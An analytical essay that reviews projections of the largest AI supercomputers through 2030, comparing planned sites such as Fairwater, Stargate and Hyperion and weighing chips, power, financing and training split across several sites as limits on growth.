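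### The sites planned for 2028 and the path to 2030

The projection for June 2028 is 3 million H100-equivalents, 2 GW of facility power and $50 billion of hardware. The next table gives the same three measures for the leading planned sites. Facility power is 1.2 times IT power for Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, and 1.4 times for the Stargate site in New Mexico, where the result matches the 2.45 GW of fuel cells planned there. Hardware cost is 26/38 of capital cost.

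| Site | Expected date | IT power | Facility power | H100-equivalents (8-bit) | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | March 2028 | 1,925 MW | 2.3 GW | 1.7 million | $50 billion |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | May 2028 | 2,263 MW | 2.7 GW | 4.5 million | $59 billion |
| Stargate New Mexico | December 2028 | 1,750 MW | 2.5 GW | 5.1 million | $45 billion |
| Hyperion | December 2028 | 1,117 MW | 1.3 GW | 2.8 million | $29 billion |
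| Hyperion | December 2029 | 2,064 MW | 2.5 GW | 5.2 million | $54 billion |

Fairwater would exceed all three projected values. However, without the rounding and the missing quarter-year, the paper's trend gives 2.7 GW and 4.1 million H100-equivalents in June 2028, almost exactly what is planned for Fairwater. The lead over the trend that Colossus 2 had in 2026 would therefore be gone by mid-2028, unless a larger site appears or an existing one expands. If Fairwater opened six months late with 2.7 GW, the trend would already be at 3.8 GW.

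Fairwater's 4.5 million H100-equivalents would also fall well short of the faster trends. The line fitted to performance records since August 2024 reaches about 8 million in May 2028. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected Hyperion and a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, to bring the performance record back to its trend around the start of 2028. Hyperion has since been delayed, and Epoch AI has cut its projection for Cedar Rapids from 3.7 million to 2.3 million H100-equivalents (*AI data centers updates*, 2026).

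The performance figures for planned sites need more caution than those for Colossus 2. The revised Cedar Rapids plan has 202,000 B300 chips and 196,800 of NVIDIA's next-generation Rubin chips. Subtracting the B300s' share of the site's planned performance leaves about 8.8 H100-equivalents per Rubin chip, more than twice the roughly four that the projection implies for 2028. But these are 8-bit figures, and NVIDIA has concentrated recent improvements on low-precision arithmetic, so the gain at 16-bit precision is probably smaller.

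Stargate New Mexico had no operating buildings when Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* (2026) appeared in July. A permit gives the end of 2027 for part of the construction work, and analysts added a year to that date to be conservative. Another Stargate site, in Shackelford County, Texas, is on a similar schedule, and Epoch AI projects that it will have 2 GW and 4.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2028. Several companies are building at about the scale projected for 2028, so the comparison doesn't depend on Fairwater alone.

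Two more doublings from Fairwater's 2,263 MW would give about 9 GW of IT power, or nearly 11 GW with cooling. Reaching that by June 2030 would require power to double about once a year. Reaching 9 GW of facility power by then would require slightly slower growth of about 1.8 times a year from May 2028. At 1.5 times a year, the rate in Epoch AI's fit to the planned sites, the leading site would have 6.3 GW in June 2030.

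No site in Epoch AI's database is on course for 9 GW. The largest announced extension is at Hyperion. Tom's Hardware reported in July 2026 that Meta was raising its plan for the site from 2 GW to 5 GW and its investment in the region to more than $50 billion. At Epoch AI's rates, construction alone would cost about $60 billion for 5 GW of IT power, so Meta's figure probably leaves out most of the cost of the chips.

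The absence of a 9 GW site is only weak evidence against the projection. Epoch AI includes a planned site only after construction has started, so its data extend only two or three years ahead. The sites it tracked in 2025 were expected to take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1 GW. A 9 GW campus would presumably take longer, but the site that leads in June 2030 may not have started construction by the end of 2026.

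## Whether power, money or chips will limit growth first

Pilz and colleagues thought that developers could probably find the chips and money for a 9 GW campus by June 2030, but that power would become the main constraint, because they knew of no industrial site that needed several gigawatts. Later evidence supports them on chips and largely on power, but money looks less certain than it did in early 2025.

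### Chips

To judge whether 2 million chips is realistic, the paper compares it with two estimates of how many AI chips manufacturers could make in 2030:

Low estimate: 2 million × 1.3^5 = 7.4 million

High estimate: 4.5 million × 2^5 = 144 million

The leading system would therefore use between 1% and 27% of a year's production. The high estimate is 19 times the low one, mostly because they assume different growth rates. Over five years, annual doubling gives 8.6 times as many chips as annual growth of 30%. The starting values also differ by a factor of 2.25. According to public reports, NVIDIA shipped 2 million H100s in 2024, while some analysts believed the company had made up to 1.5 million in the last quarter alone.

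The calculation contains two small errors. It treats 4.5 million chips as one year's output, but that figure combines 500,000 chips from 2023 with an assumed 4 million from 2024. It also applies only five years of growth from 2024, which gives output for 2029 rather than 2030. Correcting both errors gives an output of 9.7 million to 256 million chips in 2030, of which the leading system would use between 0.8% and 21%.

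*Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, a 2024 Epoch AI report by Sevilla et al., is the source of the growth rates. It found that chip output depended mainly on the supply of high-bandwidth memory and on advanced packaging, the step that joins this memory to the processor. Packaging capacity at TSMC, which manufactures NVIDIA's chips, had recently grown by 30% to 100% a year. The H100s expected in 2024 needed only about 5% of TSMC's capacity for that generation of chips, so the silicon itself was not scarce.

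More recent data narrow the range. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If performance per chip improved by a factor of 1.38 to 1.60 a year, as given earlier, the number of chips grew by a factor of about 1.6 to 1.8. Growth at that rate from the same 2024 starting points would give roughly 34 million to 136 million chips in 2030, of which the leading system would need about 2% to 6%. World supply has grown almost as fast as the leading system's performance (2.54 times a year), so on these trends the leading system would not need a growing share of that supply.

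A single supplier has already shipped more computing power in one quarter than the whole of Colossus 2 contains. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with the performance of 2 million H100s.

Demand still exceeds supply, however, and memory remains a weak point. New Kerala's *AI Capex Boom Strains Hyperscalers' Cash Flow, DRAM Makers Gain Power* (May 2026) reported a finding by the investment bank Jefferies that supply constraints had given the three remaining memory makers unprecedented power over prices. Such a shortage would probably slow the industry as a whole before it stopped the largest project, whose owner can outbid smaller customers. It would also raise the price of chips, so paying for them would become part of the problem.

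### Forecasts of power demand

Other forecasts of power demand for 2030 are close to 9 GW, but they rest on similar trends. The 2024 report by Epoch AI started from a training run for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B model, which used 16,000 H100s and about 27 MW. On trend, the largest run of 2030 would need 5,000 times as many operations. The researchers expected chips to become four times as efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to halve the power needed, and training runs to last three times as long:

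27 MW × 5,000 / (4 × 2 × 3) = 5.6 GW

They rounded this to 6 GW. Without the switch to 8-bit arithmetic, the result would be 11 GW. The assumed increase in training time is plausible, because it would extend Llama's 72-day run to about seven months, less than the 8.6 months that Epoch AI now considers the best length.

According to Pilz and colleagues, a 2025 RAND report by Pilz, Mahmood and Heim reached the same figure as the supercomputer paper. This is weak confirmation, since Pilz and Heim worked on both. In August 2025, Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) forecast that the largest training runs would need 4 to 16 GW by 2030. They did not model in detail whether anyone could supply that much power.

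### Supplying 9 GW to one site

A 9 GW campus that relied on the grid would need more power than the largest US power plant can produce or any single US transmission corridor can carry over long distances. The largest plant, the Grand Coulee Dam, has a capacity of 6.8 GW, and the highest-capacity corridors carry 6 to 7 GW over long distances, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* (October 2025). According to the 2024 report, campuses of 2 to 5 GW were feasible by 2030, and local power supplies were unlikely to support more than 10 GW.

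Waiting times may be a greater obstacle than capacity. Requests to connect more than 200 MW to the grid take over 55 months to process, so a company that wanted a connection by June 2030 would have had to apply by November 2025. In Northern Virginia, the world's largest data centre market, the wait is up to seven years, according to *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. CSIS adds that large cloud companies can't get enough electricity even for the chips they already own.

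Regional grids are short of power too. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* reports that the main Texas grid operator, ERCOT, expects a power shortfall in summer 2028. PJM, the largest US grid, could not buy enough future generating capacity in 2025 to cover its projected demand. The Information reported that the grid could supply only eight buildings at the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, until new transmission lines were ready, although Oracle had spoken of as many as 20.

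A company that builds its own power plant avoids the queue for a grid connection but still faces a shortage of equipment. Lead times for large transformers have grown from months to years, and gas turbines are even scarcer, according to *The Great Power Up* by the law firm Foley & Lardner. An OpenAI manager told The Information that the company had almost considered assembling its own transformers.

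The Carnegie Endowment (2026) lists political resistance, along with grid capacity and permitting rules, as a constraint that is tightening in the United States. Some opponents have won moratoria on new data centres, and a Heatmap headline in Faster, Please!'s *FP Week in Review 46* refers to lawsuits that call these bans unconstitutional. Local opposition threatens one giant campus more than a group of smaller sites, because a single refusal can stop the whole project.

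### The case that companies can buy their way past the power limit

A December 2025 essay by Ho, Edelman and colleagues, listed in Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, argues that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think. Epoch AI estimated in July 2026 that AI uses only a few percent of US electricity, less than air conditioning or lighting.

Power plants also cost much less than chips. The 2024 report put the construction cost of a gas plant at about $900 per kilowatt, or $2,500 with carbon capture. At those prices, 9 GW would cost $8 billion to $23 billion, or 4% to 11% of the projected $200 billion for hardware. Running that capacity at full load without carbon capture would cost about $3.5 billion a year, at 4.5 cents per kilowatt-hour. Even if turbine shortages tripled the construction cost, a company that had already committed $200 billion to chips would have good reason to pay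 it.

Some companies have already paid extra to get power sooner. CSIS notes that xAI rented mobile gas generators in Memphis because a grid connection would have taken too long, even though their electricity cost far more per unit than a large power plant's. In October 2025, Epoch AI knew of no planned AI data centre with more than 1 GW of off-grid generation. The fuel cells planned for Stargate New Mexico would supply more than twice that. The developer Crusoe said that its 1.8 GW site in Wyoming could eventually expand to 10 GW, which would exceed the 9 GW projected for the leading supercomputer of 2030.

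The main difficulty is building so much generation in one place by 2030. The United States added a net 25 GW of gas capacity a year between 2000 and 2010, or 9 GW in less than five months, but those plants were spread across the country. Although a gas plant can take less than two years to build, the most recent US power stations above 3 GW took around five. A site of that size would also need a major gas pipeline. A campus of 2 to 5 GW in June 2030 therefore looks much more likely than one of 9 GW, and a company that wanted 9 GW would probably have to generate most of it on site.

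### Money

Pilz and colleagues add about $10 billion per gigawatt for the facility, or $90 billion, to the $200 billion of hardware, for a total of $290 billion. Epoch AI's newer rate of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power gives a similar total of $311 billion. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has estimated up to $50 billion per gigawatt, according to The Information, which would bring the total to as much as $450 billion.

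According to the paper, such sums were compatible with spending plans at the time, such as Microsoft's $80 billion for 2025 and up to $500 billion over four years for Stargate. Spending has since risen quickly. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* puts capital spending by the largest cloud companies at $416 billion in 2025 and $777 billion in 2026. Analysts' consensus is $1.1 trillion for 2027 and only slightly more, $1.2 trillion, for 2030.

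If that forecast is right, the projection becomes harder to finance each year. The leading system projected for 2027 would cost about $35 billion with its buildings, or 3% of these companies' spending that year. The 2030 system would cost 24% of that year's spending. If five companies split $1.2 trillion equally, each would have $240 billion a year, less than the price of the campus. One of them could afford it by spreading the cost over three years, but that would take about 40% of its budget each year. But the forecasts could be too low. The consensus for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web (2026).

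These companies can no longer count on their own income to pay for such growth. In June 2026, Epoch AI compared capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle with their operating cash flow, the cash a business generates before investment. Spending was growing about 70% a year and cash flow about 23%, so spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Oracle had already passed that point, while Microsoft would not reach it until about the third quarter of 2028. Epoch AI presents these dates as simple extrapolations. All five companies remain profitable because accounting rules spread the cost of equipment over its useful life.

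Once spending exceeds cash flow, further growth requires savings, loans or new shares. Alphabet recently raised $85 billion by selling shares, and Amazon has sold bonds, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*. Leasing lets companies postpone much of the cost. The investment firm PIMCO counts $822 billion of future lease commitments that the large cloud companies have not yet recorded on their balance sheets, up from $675 billion at the end of February 2026. It also says that very large bond sales have begun to test how much debt investors are willing to buy.

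The best evidence that outside finance is available comes from Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (August 2026). It traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind data centres and chips for Anthropic, which had less than $9 billion in annualized revenue when it announced the plan. About $15.2 billion pays for data centres at five sites. Another $34.5 billion goes to a separate company that buys Google TPUs, leases them to Anthropic for five years and repays the lenders from the lease payments.

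Broadcom, which profits from the sale of the TPUs, guarantees $30 billion of the chip debt. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the equipment, and must then cover most of any remaining loss to the guaranteed lenders. Most of the guaranteed debt pays 5.75% interest, while the other $4.5 billion pays 8.5%, partly because the guaranteed lenders have the right to be repaid first.

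Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth. The evidence supports this well for deals of this size, but $290 billion is about six times as much. Lenders also relied on a guarantee for 87% of the chip debt, and financing $200 billion of hardware the same way would require a supplier to guarantee about $174 billion. However, Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $47 billion by May 2026, which should make its promises more credible. The lenders also plan similar deals for more than 20 GW of computing through 2028.

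Both Epoch AI analyses came before the sell-off in AI shares in autumn 2026. Lower share prices make it more expensive to raise money by selling shares, and could make lenders less willing to rely on AI companies' future revenue. Plans that still need funding, as a $290 billion campus for 2030 would, are more at risk than existing commitments. Pilz and colleagues made every trend conditional on AI earning enough to justify the investment. A shortage of funding could therefore slow the growth of the whole industry, including companies that had solved their power problems.

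### Splitting a training run across sites

A company that can't get 9 GW at one site could split training among several. The simplest method is data parallelism, in which each site has a full copy of the model and processes part of each batch of training data. Each site calculates a gradient, which is how the model's parameters should change based on its part of the batch. The sites then combine their gradients, update their copies and start the next batch. This works well if exchanging gradients takes much less time than processing a batch.

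Epoch AI modelled a hypothetical 10 GW training run spread across 23 sites in the eastern United States. Each site would be near a gas plant with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity, and 4,800 km of dedicated optical fibre would connect the sites. The model would have 72 trillion parameters and train on 2,000 trillion tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process. Training is efficient only up to a certain batch size, the number of tokens processed per update, which Epoch AI estimated at 1.1 billion. The run would therefore need about 1.8 million updates, and finishing in 100 days would leave 4.8 seconds for each.

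The researchers set a limit of about 0.25 seconds for each exchange, so that communication would add at most 5% to the training time. A signal takes 0.024 seconds to travel around the network. At 16 bits per parameter, the gradients come to 1.15 × 10^15 bits, which take 0.19 seconds to send at 6 petabits (6 × 10^15 bits) per second. The total of about 0.22 seconds is just within the limit.

The network linking the campuses would need 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable. Epoch AI estimates that the fibre would cost $290 million and the switches $120 million. The total of $410 million is about 0.14% of the $290 billion projected for the 2030 system. A training run split across the campuses would take at most five days longer than on a single campus.

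Splitting training across sites also has practical drawbacks that are harder to quantify. More network links create more ways for a run to fail, and the company would need permits in many states. A future training method might also require far more communication than data parallelism does. Epoch AI therefore expects companies to build the largest single sites they can and to split training only when they have no alternative. The current trend towards reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and synthetic data makes splitting easier, because much of that work needs little communication between sites.

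Companies have already begun to split training between sites. Google's Gemini 1.0 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 were reportedly trained across several AI supercomputers, and in May 2025 NVIDIA tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 km apart. Microsoft plans to connect large sites, including Fairwater, in different regions. These efforts rely on private, high-capacity links. Training over the public internet is much harder, and Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* concludes that projects that train this way are unlikely to gather as much computing power as the leading companies this decade.

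If a company splits a training run across sites, the run is limited by the company's total power rather than the power at one site. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the best-supplied company could use about 8 GW across the United States for a single run by 2030, with a range of 2 to 45 GW. For the central figure, Epoch assumed that US AI data centres would have 30 GW in total and that one company could devote 26% of it to the run.

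That total now looks too low. AI data centres worldwide already had about 30 GW of power capacity at the end of 2025. The United States has received 72% of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022, which suggests that more than 20 GW of that power capacity was there. Epoch AI and EPRI considered over 50 GW plausible for the United States by 2030, and Anthropic expected the country's AI sector to need at least 50 GW by 2028. At 50 GW, the same 26% share would be 13 GW.

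The projected 9 GW for a single campus would then be a poor measure of how much computing a company had. In April 2026, Epoch AI projected that OpenAI's Stargate programme would exceed 9 GW across seven US sites by 2029, a year before the projected date for a single campus.
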